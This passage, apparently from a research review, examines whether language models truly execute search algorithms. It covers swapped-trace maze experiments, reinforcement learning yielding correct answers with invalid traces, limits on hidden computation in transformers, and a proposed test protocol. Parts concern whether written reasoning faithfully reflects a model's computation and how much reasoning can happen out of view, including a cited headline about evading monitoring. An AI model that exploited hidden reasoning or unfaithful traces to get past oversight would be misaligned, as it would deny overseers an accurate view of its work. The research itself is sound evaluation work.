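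This shows that a model of this kind can solve these mazes without writing out a relevant search. Valmeekam and colleagues go further and conclude that the gain from traces is unrelated to what the steps mean to a reader. But the model trained on correct traces may use a different method from the swapped model. If it relies on its trace, a trace that goes wrong on an unfamiliar maze will spoil its plan. The swapped model has learned that its trace is irrelevant, so a wrong trace doesn't harm its plan. The gap on caves is what one would expect if the model trained on correct traces depended on its steps.

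Garbled text may also explain much of the swapped model's lead in correct plans, which averages 17 percentage points over the five maze types. The validator couldn't parse 31.1% of the normal Searchformer-style model's traces, compared with 4.5% of the swapped model's.

It is harder to explain why irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% on Wilson mazes. They might give the model extra computation before it outputs a path. They might also teach it something general about grids, such as which coordinates are adjacent, since every swapped trace is still a proper search of a real maze. Training on traces of meaningless symbols would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a model. It also doesn't report a model trained on Searchformer-style paths alone, so we can't tell whether the swapped traces helped on caves or the correct ones hurt.

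In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was lower with a mix of swapped and unswapped traces than with either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

The researchers made the swap in the training data, and each model wrote its own trace at test time. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the swap as replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, which could be read as saying that the researchers gave an already trained model a wrong trace and it ignored it.

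### Rewarding the answer alone

Developers usually train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers whether or not the steps are right. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with 10,000 new mazes for each model. The Wilson model's accuracy on its own mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces stayed valid. The swapped Wilson model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but it still produced no valid traces.

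By contrast, the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% correct plans on its own mazes, but the share of those plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct plans with valid traces fell from 46% to 39% of all responses, while correct plans with invalid traces rose from 11% to 50%. A model that once wrote mostly valid searches can therefore stop doing so while its answers improve. The most common fault, closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, more than doubled. Leaving out `create` lines would produce this fault, but the paper doesn't say whether that was the cause.

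Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning can also make up for bad traces in a pretrained model. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on school maths problems, some with errors planted in the solutions. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when all the examples were corrupted, but reinforcement learning brought it to about 60% in either case. (They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.)

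They conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. A simpler cause of part of the initial damage is that two thirds of their corrupted set-ups also taught the model wrong final answers, which the maze experiment never did. In their most striking result, a model that started from just eight incorrect three-line sums scored 69.3%, while one that started from eight correct sums scored 60.9%. It's hard to see why wrong sums should be better, so differences of that size may be chance.

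### Where irrelevant traces stop helping

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model about twenty times as large. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with each A* step written as an English sentence. The table shows correct plans and, in brackets, the share of those plans that had valid traces.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Searchformer-style |
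|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, asked directly | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 (100) | 99.9 (100) | 99.3 (100) | 53.4 (33.7) | 6.0 (6.6) |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 (0) | 98.2 (0) | 76.6 (0) | 38.1 (0) | 0.7 (0) |

They call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, and the swapped model did again solve most mazes with no valid traces. In other respects the results were the opposite. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five maze types, by 23 points on the depth-first mazes, and every correct plan on the three types without loops had a valid trace. Swapped traces were no better than no traces, and much worse on caves, so the benefit of irrelevant steps that made the original experiment surprising did not reappear.

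Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have seen mazes in pretraining and only needed to learn the answer format. That would explain the high scores without traces, but not why correct traces helped so much on depth-first mazes, which have long corridors and few branches.

The printed training example makes this check harder to interpret. Its task is to find a route from (21,18) to (10,0), but its trace and path connect (8,8) and (16,16), and both run backwards from the goal. The example may be faulty. If the real training traces also ran backwards, the model had to output the distance from start to goal before writing any of the search.

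Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up study on school maths, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A program can check each line of a trace against the quantities that step should use. The training problems took up to 15 operations, and the test problems up to 23. Besides swapping traces, the researchers scrambled the words in the first part of some traces and left the rest intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

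| Training | 4 operations | 8 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 100 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| No trace | 100 | 84.6 | 48.9 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped traces | 100 | 66.4 | 29.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped models did little better than guessing on long problems, though they solved short ones. They were never better than models with no trace at all. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those on mazes because the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, while a longer maths problem needs more steps that depend on one another, and a model can do only a limited number of these internally before it has to write something down.

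The study also shows why an invalid trace may still have produced the answer. On the hardest problems, the model trained on correct traces gave 750 correct answers with invalid traces, 31.6% of its correct answers. In 234 of these, a step used the wrong quantity but still arrived at the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. A model could follow either kind of trace exactly and get the right answer, just as a depth-first search can still succeed after a missed push if the cell is already on the stack. The checker couldn't parse another 352 traces, so it couldn't identify what had gone wrong in them.

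The scrambled traces were invalid by design, but the model did far better with them than with no trace. It could use their later sentences, which were still in order.

### The case against reading traces as thought

The maze results are central to a wider argument by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026). In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they urge researchers to stop calling these traces reasoning or thinking. They argue that a sensible-looking trace is no reason to trust the answer, because the usual training doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, though they don't claim that it never does. They cite one of their own studies, in which seeing a model's trace made people more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was right.

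They offer a tentative alternative. For a task T, there may be some added text A that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(solved | T + A) > P(solved | T)

Training then teaches the model to write such text itself. On this account, the text need not make sense to a reader, and an A* trace would be just one kind of text that works.

They also object to treating trace length as a measure of effort. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's traces were longer when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On Searchformer-style mazes, which were unfamiliar to the model, the correlation was 0.02. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, concludes that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is. However, most of the model's traces on Wilson mazes were valid, and a valid trace must be about as long as the A* run it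 copies. The model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so those traces show only that trace length is unpredictable when the model fails.

The group's other example is a grid with no walls, where the Wilson model solved 5 of 100 cases and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. The group describes these grids as trivial for A*. Under some tie-breaking rules, A* can expand nearly every cell, but even that run would take only about 9,000 tokens in this format.

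Most published replies concern other experiments. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results in *The Illusion of Thinking* came from a training quirk and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He didn't address the maze study. All the researchers interviewed for the article, including Kambhampati, accepted that negative findings about small open models might not apply to the newest ones. Kambhampati still thinks models mostly rely on a growing stock of examples rather than learning the algorithm behind a reasoning process.

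The position paper recommends checking the solution rather than relying on the trace. Checking the solution can't settle whether a model ran A*, because that question is about the steps. The paper's strongest evidence also comes from models that had no instructions to run an algorithm.

### Models that were only prompted

Training a model on swapped traces teaches it to produce answers that don't depend on its written steps. Models given a procedure in a prompt haven't had this training, and there is stronger evidence that their written steps produce their answers.

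*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested 25 open models on a task that involves no search. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists 2 to 24 swaps between two boxes. After three worked examples, the model writes the contents of all four boxes after every swap and then the answer. Xin replaced one line of the written solution with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue.

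Suppose the boxes hold C, B, A, D, but the edited line has D, B, A, C. If the next step swaps the contents of boxes 2 and 4, a model that works from the edited line writes D, C, A, B, while one that tracks the letters some other way writes C, D, A, B.

The larger models almost always worked from the edited line. Qwen3 14B did so in 97% of cases before post-training and nearly 100% after it, and Gemma 3 12B in 98%. No model went back to the true arrangement more than 6% of the time. The smallest Qwen3 model followed the edit only 16–18% of the time, mainly because it couldn't keep track of the boxes in the first place.

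Xin also asked the models for the answer without any written steps. With four or more swaps, all the models that could do the task in writing fell to chance (1 in 24), so they needed the written steps to answer reliably. With those steps, the post-trained Qwen3 14B was right 99.7% of the time even after 24 swaps.

Research on models' internal states is consistent with this. Kudo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answers to small arithmetic problems from a model's internal state. Before the model began to write its steps, the probes could identify an intermediate result 50.5% of the time and the final answer 17.9% of the time. Once it was writing, their accuracy reached 95–100%. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-tested this and also found no evidence that the model had the intermediate result before it started writing, although one of its methods was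 inconclusive at that point in the text.

A model has little choice but to use the written steps in these tasks, because no shortcut gives the order of the boxes after 24 swaps. In a maze, a model can often guess a route from the positions of the start and goal. Each line of Xin's task also contains all the information required to write the next, and the answer just repeats the last line. In A*, the model must still trace the path back through the parents after the search reaches the goal, and the Wilson model often got the path wrong at that step.

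## Search without written steps

All eight GridRoute prompts asked for only the path, so any search had to happen inside the network. How much it can search this way depends on how many sequential steps it can carry out before it has to output something.

### One pass through the layers

Nearly all language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text can collect information from earlier positions at the same time. One pass can therefore do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can be done in sequence, with each using the result of the one before.

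Writing out steps avoids this limit because each written token adds another full pass to the chain. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that only the written tokens in a transformer carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. If layer 20 has computed which cell to expand next, layer 5 can't use that result until the model has written the cell down and started a new pass.

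They measure the limit by counting the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one readable token and the next. For the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, with one billion parameters, the chain is at most

4,370 + 8 · log₂ T

operations long, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 4,490, and the bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662. These operations are much smaller than steps of a search, since adding up 1,000 numbers already takes a chain of ten. A longer prompt hardly helps either. Doubling its length adds only eight operations to the smallest model's bound.

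A model that outputs only a path still runs more than one forward pass, because it writes the path as text. A path of 58 moves has 59 cells, and the model runs at least one pass for each. But its written text contains only the path so far, with no frontier or visited set, and it has to choose the first move before it has written anything.

If a network expanded one cell per layer, the A* run with 899 expansions before the goal would need 899 layers. In practice, even two dependent steps can be too many, as happened with the finite-state machines when models had to apply two actions before answering. To search a large map in one pass, a network needs a method with far fewer sequential steps.

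### Training a network to look ahead

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found such a method in small transformers that they had trained from scratch. Each problem lists the one-way links of a graph without cycles, in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The network answers with one token, the next node on a path to the goal, so it has no room to write out a search. Their printed example looks like this:

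```
links: 4→1   8→3   3→6   8→4   2→3      start: 8      goal: 6
```

From node 8, the links lead to 3 and 4. The branch through 3 reaches the goal, while the branch through 4 ends at node 1, so the network has to look two links ahead to choose correctly. Saparov and colleagues call this number the lookahead. It is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter.

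The main network had six layers and handled graphs of up to 41 nodes. The researchers trained copies of it on different kinds of graph, using 883 million examples for each copy. In the random graphs, the lookahead was usually 1 or 2. The star graphs had several straight branches leading out from the start. The "balanced" graphs covered every lookahead equally and left no easy shortcuts. The table gives percentage accuracy on new problems.

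| Training graphs | Random graphs | Lookahead 2 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 100 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

With a lookahead of 20, two branches take up all 41 nodes, so the network has two options and a score of 49% is no better than guessing. The network trained on random graphs scored 99% on other random graphs but failed when the goal was five links away. Testing only on random graphs would not have revealed this failure.

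### Merging sets of reachable nodes

To find out how the trained networks chose a node, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time. These weights set how much information one position takes from another. They noted which changes in the last layer lowered the network's score for its own answer, then worked back through the earlier layers to find the weights that affected the ones they had identified. To see what information each of these attention operations used, they replaced a node's number in the input with an unused one, or blanked out a position, and checked whether the operation changed. They kept only the operations that formed an unbroken chain from the input to the answer.

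The network appears to search from every node at once. For each node, it stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In each layer, it takes a node at the edge of that set and merges in that node's own set. If the set for node 1 extends to node 3, and the set for node 3 extends to node 5, one merge establishes that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The method also works backwards, with each set containing nodes from which a given node can be reached.

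Because each merge can join two stretches of equal length, the reach at best doubles per layer:

| Merging layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path covered, in moves | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The shortest path between opposite corners of an empty 30×30 grid has 58 moves. Five merging layers cover only 32 moves, so the network needs at least six layers (log₂ 58, rounded up). A search that spread outwards by one move per layer would need 58 layers. The network may need further layers to read the map and pick the answer, and it also has to store sets of up to 900 cells.

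The trained networks didn't reach this minimum. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, between 69% and 86% of merges joined the largest sets available, depending on the test problems. Perfect merges weren't necessary, since five of them cover 32 links and the network had six layers. Similar spare capacity explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 did well at 13 and 14 before its accuracy declined to chance at longer lookaheads.

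The extraction method found an unbroken chain of merges in 92–99% of problems for the network trained on the full range, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. But it also found one in 88% of the lookahead-5 problems for the network trained on random graphs, which got only 26% of such problems right. Finding a chain therefore doesn't prove that the answer came from it, since the chain can be present when the answer is wrong. The evidence that merging produced the answers is much stronger for the network trained on the full range, because it was also nearly always right. Saparov and colleagues accept that this network may use other methods alongside merging.

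### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of up to 50 nodes, with 14 runs for each graph size and 236 million examples per run. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. On 31-node graphs, they found no clear relation between network size and the amount of training needed, from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search.

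That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their main network learned the task on graphs of up to 41 nodes when it had nearly four times as many examples. Also, 60 million parameters is tiny for a language model, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

The researchers also let networks write out the steps of the search. In one version, the input contained the graph and the nodes a depth-first search had visited so far, and the network had to predict the next node. Any legal choice counted as correct. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, which fits the idea that writing out steps reduces the computation needed in each pass. Learning still became harder on larger graphs. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation overall. Splitting each step into choosing a visited node and then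 choosing one of its unvisited neighbours didn't remove the difficulty with larger graphs either.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes intermediate text can in principle carry out any computation. Saparov and colleagues cite this proof, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a transformer. However, Valmeekam and colleagues' Wilson model often wrote valid A* traces for much larger problems. It had about six times as many parameters, and its task was more regular, since cell (3,4) is always beside cell (3,5). In Saparov and colleagues' graphs, any node could link to any other, and the network had to read every connection from the prompt.

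### Maps inside small networks

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks on 4×4 grids whose cells had random two-letter names. The prompt described a walk through the grid as a list of cell names and compass directions. One network learned to continue random walks, and another learned to give a shortest path between two cells after a walk that visited all 16 cells.

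The random-walk network built something like a map. By layer 8, a linear formula could recover a cell's coordinates from the network's internal state with good accuracy. The researchers erased the information stored at the direction words and tested the network on completing loops of 4 to 12 moves. It failed almost every time when they erased the information in the early layers, but was always right when they did so at layer 8. By then the network had combined the directions into positions and could complete the loops without them.

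The shortest-path network scored 100% on its own task without forming such a map, and it depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. On 5×5 grids, it found only 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge to the opposite edge. Further training on random walks raised this to 78%, but the network still relied on the direction words.

These grids had no walls, so a network could find a shortest path without searching, by adding up the directions between the two cells. Saparov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ivanitskiy and colleagues that used mazes and found representations of the map inside small transformers. Such a representation is useful for search, but finding one doesn't show what procedure the network runs on it.

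### A depth-first path without a stack

Merging reachable sets is neither depth-first search nor A*. It has no stack or priority queue, and it doesn't expand cells one after another, so it has no order of expansion to compare with theirs. If a network also tracked distances, it could use this method to return a shortest path on every map. A grader who saw only the path couldn't tell whether this method or A* produced it.

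A network could also work out the exact depth-first path without a stack, even though the path's long detours make this seem unlikely. On the 4×4 grid, the pushing order makes the search try up first, then down, left and right. The network could find the path by starting at S and repeatedly moving to the first neighbour in that order from which the goal can still be reached without crossing the path so far. This gives the same path because depth-first search backs out of a neighbour exactly when the goal can't be reached from there without crossing the path so far.

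For example, when the path has reached (3,1) through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), the cell above is already on the path and the cell below is off the grid. The cell to the left, (3,0), leads only to (2,0), and the path blocks every way on from there. So the next move is right, to (3,2). The written search entered (3,0) and (2,0) at steps 7 and 8 before returning, while this method never enters them. Both produce the same 9-move path.

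To choose each move, a model needs only the path so far, which is already in the text, and the set of cells that can still reach the goal, which is the kind of thing merging can compute in few layers. None of these experiments found a language model doing this. But because it's possible, an exact depth-first path is good evidence that a model followed the stated order of preference, and much weaker evidence that it kept a stack or backtracked.

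### What leading models can do

In 2026, leading models became able to solve much harder problems without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expresses this difficulty as the time a person would need to solve equally hard maths problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI's figures as 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese technology news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's December figures as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for earlier models.

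Results on puzzles are different. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports 37 tests in which Astra was prompted to answer immediately and produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares Astra's accuracy with GPT-5.5's on some of the tests closest to search. The last column gives an estimate of how long people take on puzzles that Astra solves 50% of the time.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human time at Astra's 50% level |
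|---|---|---|---|
| Following up to ten lookups in a row | 63% | 100% | too easy to estimate |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | about 20 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | about 1 minute |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | about 2 minutes |

In the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves balls between pegs to turn one arrangement into another. Astra's performance on this puzzle is equivalent to about 20 seconds of human work, so the half-hour figure for maths is a poor guide to how much searching it can do. The post's overall estimate of 15–40 minutes is also uncertain. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the tests, so the researchers added ten imaginary harder tests and assumed it would fail them all. Without those, the same calculation gave 150 minutes.

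Irrelevant text sometimes helped. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 percentage points. The extra positions let the network do more work in parallel, although they add almost nothing to the number of steps it can take in sequence. This may partly explain why traces from the wrong maze helped Valmeekam and colleagues' small models.

In an informal test with 24 questions, Subramani found that Astra could chain roughly four or five facts without writing out any steps, compared with two or three for Sol. In one question, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra's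 score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero.

Chaining facts may be harder than following links in a prompt because merging steps doesn't help. A network can merge the links A→B and B→C before determining whether it will need either, but it can't look up a city's airport until it has identified the city.

More layers don't obviously explain the improvement. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that the longest possible hidden computation has grown slowly in models with downloadable weights. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that Astra passes its data through some layers more than once, which would give it several chances to look up a fact. Raschka, who has written about reports of this design, notes that reused layers add hidden computation just as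 extra layers do.

For a network that merges reachable sets, even doubling the number of merges could matter a great deal, since six perfect merges cover 64 moves and twelve cover 4,096. It is unknown whether Astra does anything like this, and none of the 37 tests contains a maze. The closest maze result is GPT-5.5's low score, with reasoning switched off, on Rodríguez Salgado's pictures.

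## A test that separates execution from imitation

The protocol below tests in-context execution. Most of its parts come from the experiments described so far, but none of those experiments combines them. A model gets a maze and an exact description of a search algorithm, and must write out the state of the search after every removal from the frontier, without using tools. Variations on the same mazes then rule out other ways of producing a convincing answer.

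| Part of the test | Rival explanation it removes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every tie settled, full state at every step | The model writes a plausible summary of a search | Published |
| Mazes on which shortcuts give another path | The model solves the maze in its own way | Adapted from work on graphs |
| A new neighbour order for each maze | The model always searches in its habitual order | Proposed |
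| A direct route that ignores walls, as a baseline | The maze is so open that no search is necessary | Proposed |
| Renamed cells and shuffled links | The model relies on familiar names or on the order of the prompt | Published for graphs |
| An altered removal rule | The model reproduces a familiar kind of run | Published for programs, proposed for search |
| A worked example with wrong steps | The model copies the example and ignores the rules | Adapted |
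| Mazes with no solution | The model always ends its search with a path | Published |
| A stack edited halfway | The answer doesn't come from the written steps | Published for simpler tasks |

### The basic task

A reference program supplies the correct run, so its rules have to settle every step. For depth-first search, this Python function is enough:

```
def search(free, start, goal, order, take=-1):
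    stack, parent, log = [(start, None)], {}, []
    while stack and goal not in parent:
        cell, source = stack.pop(take if len(stack) > 1 else -1)
        if cell not in parent:            # an old copy is discarded
            parent[cell] = source         # mark on removal, not on pushing
            if cell != goal:
                for dr, dc in order:
                    n = (cell[0] + dr, cell[1] + dc)
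                    if n in free and n not in parent:
                        stack.append((n, cell))
        log.append((cell, [c for c, _ in stack], sorted(parent)))
    return parent, log
```

Here `free` is the set of open cells, and `order` lists the four moves in the order the function pushes them. With the order right, left, down, up, the function produces the 12-step run and 9-move path on the 4×4 grid.

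The prompt states the same rules in words. It requires one line for each cell removed from the stack, listing that cell, the whole stack and the visited set, with the path on the last line. Kapoor and colleagues required a complete record of this kind and specified how to break every tie, so this part of the test has a precedent. A prompt for A* must also specify the heuristic, the tie-breaking rule and how to handle duplicates.

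Testers can run downloadable models themselves and be sure that no code interpreter is involved. With a commercial model, they need an interface that offers no code execution. The mazes should be new. Jiang and colleagues used fixed random seeds so that others could repeat their work, but published mazes are no longer a fair test for a model that has trained on them. Testers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the seed private until the test is over and then publishing it.

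A model may also fail because it misunderstands the notation. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, checked for this before their main experiment, in which models had to run programs according to formal rules. They asked models to match each rule with its description, choosing from five options, and most models were nearly perfect. The equivalent for search is a set of single-step questions in which the model is given a correct state and must write the next line.

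### Mazes on which shortcuts fail

On the 4×4 grid, the requested search returns a path of 9 moves, while a shortcut that finds the shortest route returns one of 5. To produce more mazes like this, the generator can run four programs on each candidate: the requested search, breadth-first search, the faulty version that marks cells when it pushes them, and a recursive version that tries neighbours in the listed order. It keeps the maze only if the requested search returns a different path from all the others.

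Mazes without loops, such as those from Jiang and colleagues, can never pass, because every correct search returns the same path. The generator can create loops by opening extra passages, as Li, Zhu and colleagues did.

The neighbour order should change from maze to maze. There are 24 possible orders. On the 4×4 grid, depth-first search finds a 5-move path with eight of them, a 7-move path with six, a 9-move path with eight and an 11-move path with two. With a third of the orders, the test therefore can't distinguish the search from a shortcut, so the generator has to check each maze together with its order. The 24 orders produce eight different paths, and each is correct for at most four orders, so a model that always gave the same path on this grid would score at most 17%.

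A* needs a different setup because, with a sound heuristic, it returns a shortest path, as breadth-first search does. The prompt can supply the heuristic as a table with one value set too high. Suppose the table gives the Manhattan distance everywhere except at (0,1), where it gives 9 although the goal is 3 moves away. Under the rule that prefers lower h, A* avoids (0,1), goes below the walls and returns a 7-move path after 10 removals. A model that returns the shorter 5-move path hasn't run the algorithm.

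The direct-route baseline draws a right-angled path from start to goal and ignores the walls. If each cell has a one-quarter chance of being a wall, a path through ten intermediate cells is clear about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), much less often than on open maps like GridRoute's. Xu and colleagues include a random baseline for each of their graph tasks, but a random path through a maze would almost never work, so any model would look good by comparison.

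### New names and shuffled links

Coordinates make it obvious which cells are adjacent. Testers can avoid this by rewriting the maze as a list of links between arbitrary names, such as "right of lamp: river". The links keep their directions, so the neighbour order still applies and the correct run changes only in its names. Shuffling the list doesn't change the run either.

In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) tested the two changes separately. They randomly renamed each graph's nodes ten times and then sorted the links, so that only the names differed. In other runs they kept the names and either shuffled the links or changed the notation. One model they tested was G1, a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on a large set of graph problems. The original prompts in that set list the links in the order of a breadth-first search from node 1, so they already contain part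 of a search.

The table gives the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter G1, in percent. An adjacency matrix is a grid of zeros and ones showing which pairs of nodes are linked.

| Task | Original list | Shuffled list | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100 | 98 | 26 |
| Breadth-first search | 93 | 94 | 7 |
| Shortest path | 57 | 40 | 8 |

Shuffling barely changed scores on the two traversals but lowered scores on shortest paths by 17 points. G1 could hardly use the matrix, although it contains the same information. G1 may have failed to read the matrix or failed to search, so the single-step questions should use the same notation as the main test.

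Renaming the nodes also exposed a shortcut in a matching task, where the original answers always divided the nodes into a low-numbered and a high-numbered block. G1's accuracy fell when the numbers were random, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that G1 had learned this pattern during fine-tuning. Larger general models handled changes of format better, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88% in three of the four text formats tested.

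Prompt order also affected performance in other experiments. *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024) reports 89% accuracy on connectivity questions when the links were listed in breadth-first order and 78% when they were in random order. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026), changing only the order of the nodes lowered one language model's score from 94.0% to 37.3%. The model did best when the nodes on the path came first, in the right order. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) renumbered the nodes and shuffled the links at the same time, and the seven-billion-parameter G1 lost 15 points. Hexadecimal node names lowered its score further.

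Long codes like these take several tokens each, so they make the prompt longer and less familiar. Short common words are a better choice.

A relabelling test also needs the original version for comparison. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) tested whether three models could tell if two graphs had the same structure. The models recognised relabelled copies at most 39% of the time, and usually far less. But they answered "different" for nearly every pair, and the experiment included no identical, unrelabelled pairs. Thushalika and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have rejected those too.

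### Rules that no textbook contains

A model may have seen thousands of depth-first search runs. If it has learned what they look like, it could continue the pattern without applying the rules in the prompt. Changing the rules would reveal this, even if changing only the mazes and names did not.

Thimmaiah and colleagues did this with short programs in a small C-like language, supplying formal rules for every operation. In one version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that + meant subtraction. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones. The table shows the percentage of programs for which each of four reasoning models from 2025 correctly predicted the final values of all variables, using the finer-grained of two sets of rules.

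| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

DeepSeek-Qwen ran programs almost perfectly when + meant addition, and it mostly handled unknown symbols. It failed when the stated rule contradicted what it had learned. Gemini followed the altered rules on these short programs, so not all models have this weakness. But on much longer, machine-generated programs, swapping the symbols' meanings cut Gemini's score from 69% to 39%.

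Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for the complete trace, with every rule and intermediate state. On the short programs, Gemini's final values were nearly always right, but it got 32% of traces exactly right under the usual meanings and 35% under the exchanged ones.

The failures may have been partly due to the long output required, so *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used a task with much shorter answers. A model only had to decide whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. Open models were still less accurate under altered rules. For example, even with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's accuracy fell from 97% to 68% when new symbols replaced the familiar ones.

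The results for exchanged meanings are harder to interpret, because an altered rule is useful only on problems where it changes the answer. The test set contains equal numbers of valid programs and each of five kinds of error, and only division by zero directly involves a symbol whose meaning changed. A model that ignored the exchange could therefore score about 83%. The best scores on the short programs were around 80%, so they are not evidence that those models followed the new rules.

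For search, a suitable change is to remove the second entry from the top of the stack whenever the stack holds at least two. Setting `take` to −2 in the Python function does this. On the 4×4 grid, with the usual pushing order, the altered search visits all 14 free cells and returns a path of 7 moves through (2,0), (2,1) and (3,1). On the same grid, a shortcut takes 5 moves and ordinary depth-first search returns a path of 9, so a model's answer alone is enough to tell which of the three it matches.

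The altered rule also improves an older control, the worked example with the right format but wrong steps. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) introduced examples of this kind. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) replaced the result of each step in an example with a random letter. This had little effect on GPT-4's ability to decode simple ciphers, apparently because the example mainly showed the model how to set out its work.

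A good example solves a different maze by consistently applying the second-from-top rule, while the prompt instructs the model to take the top entry. Random mistakes in the example would be harder to trace in the model's output. On the 4×4 grid, a model that follows the instructions returns 9 moves, and one that copies the example returns 7. The test also needs a correct example of the same length, because *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that even correct examples can make models do worse.

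### Mazes with no solution

A model that only imitates a search may report a path even when none exists. Filling (0,2) and (3,2) on the 4×4 grid completes a wall down the third column. A correct depth-first search then expands the eight cells on the left, discards three duplicate stack entries for cells it has already expanded, and stops with an empty stack, which proves that no path exists.

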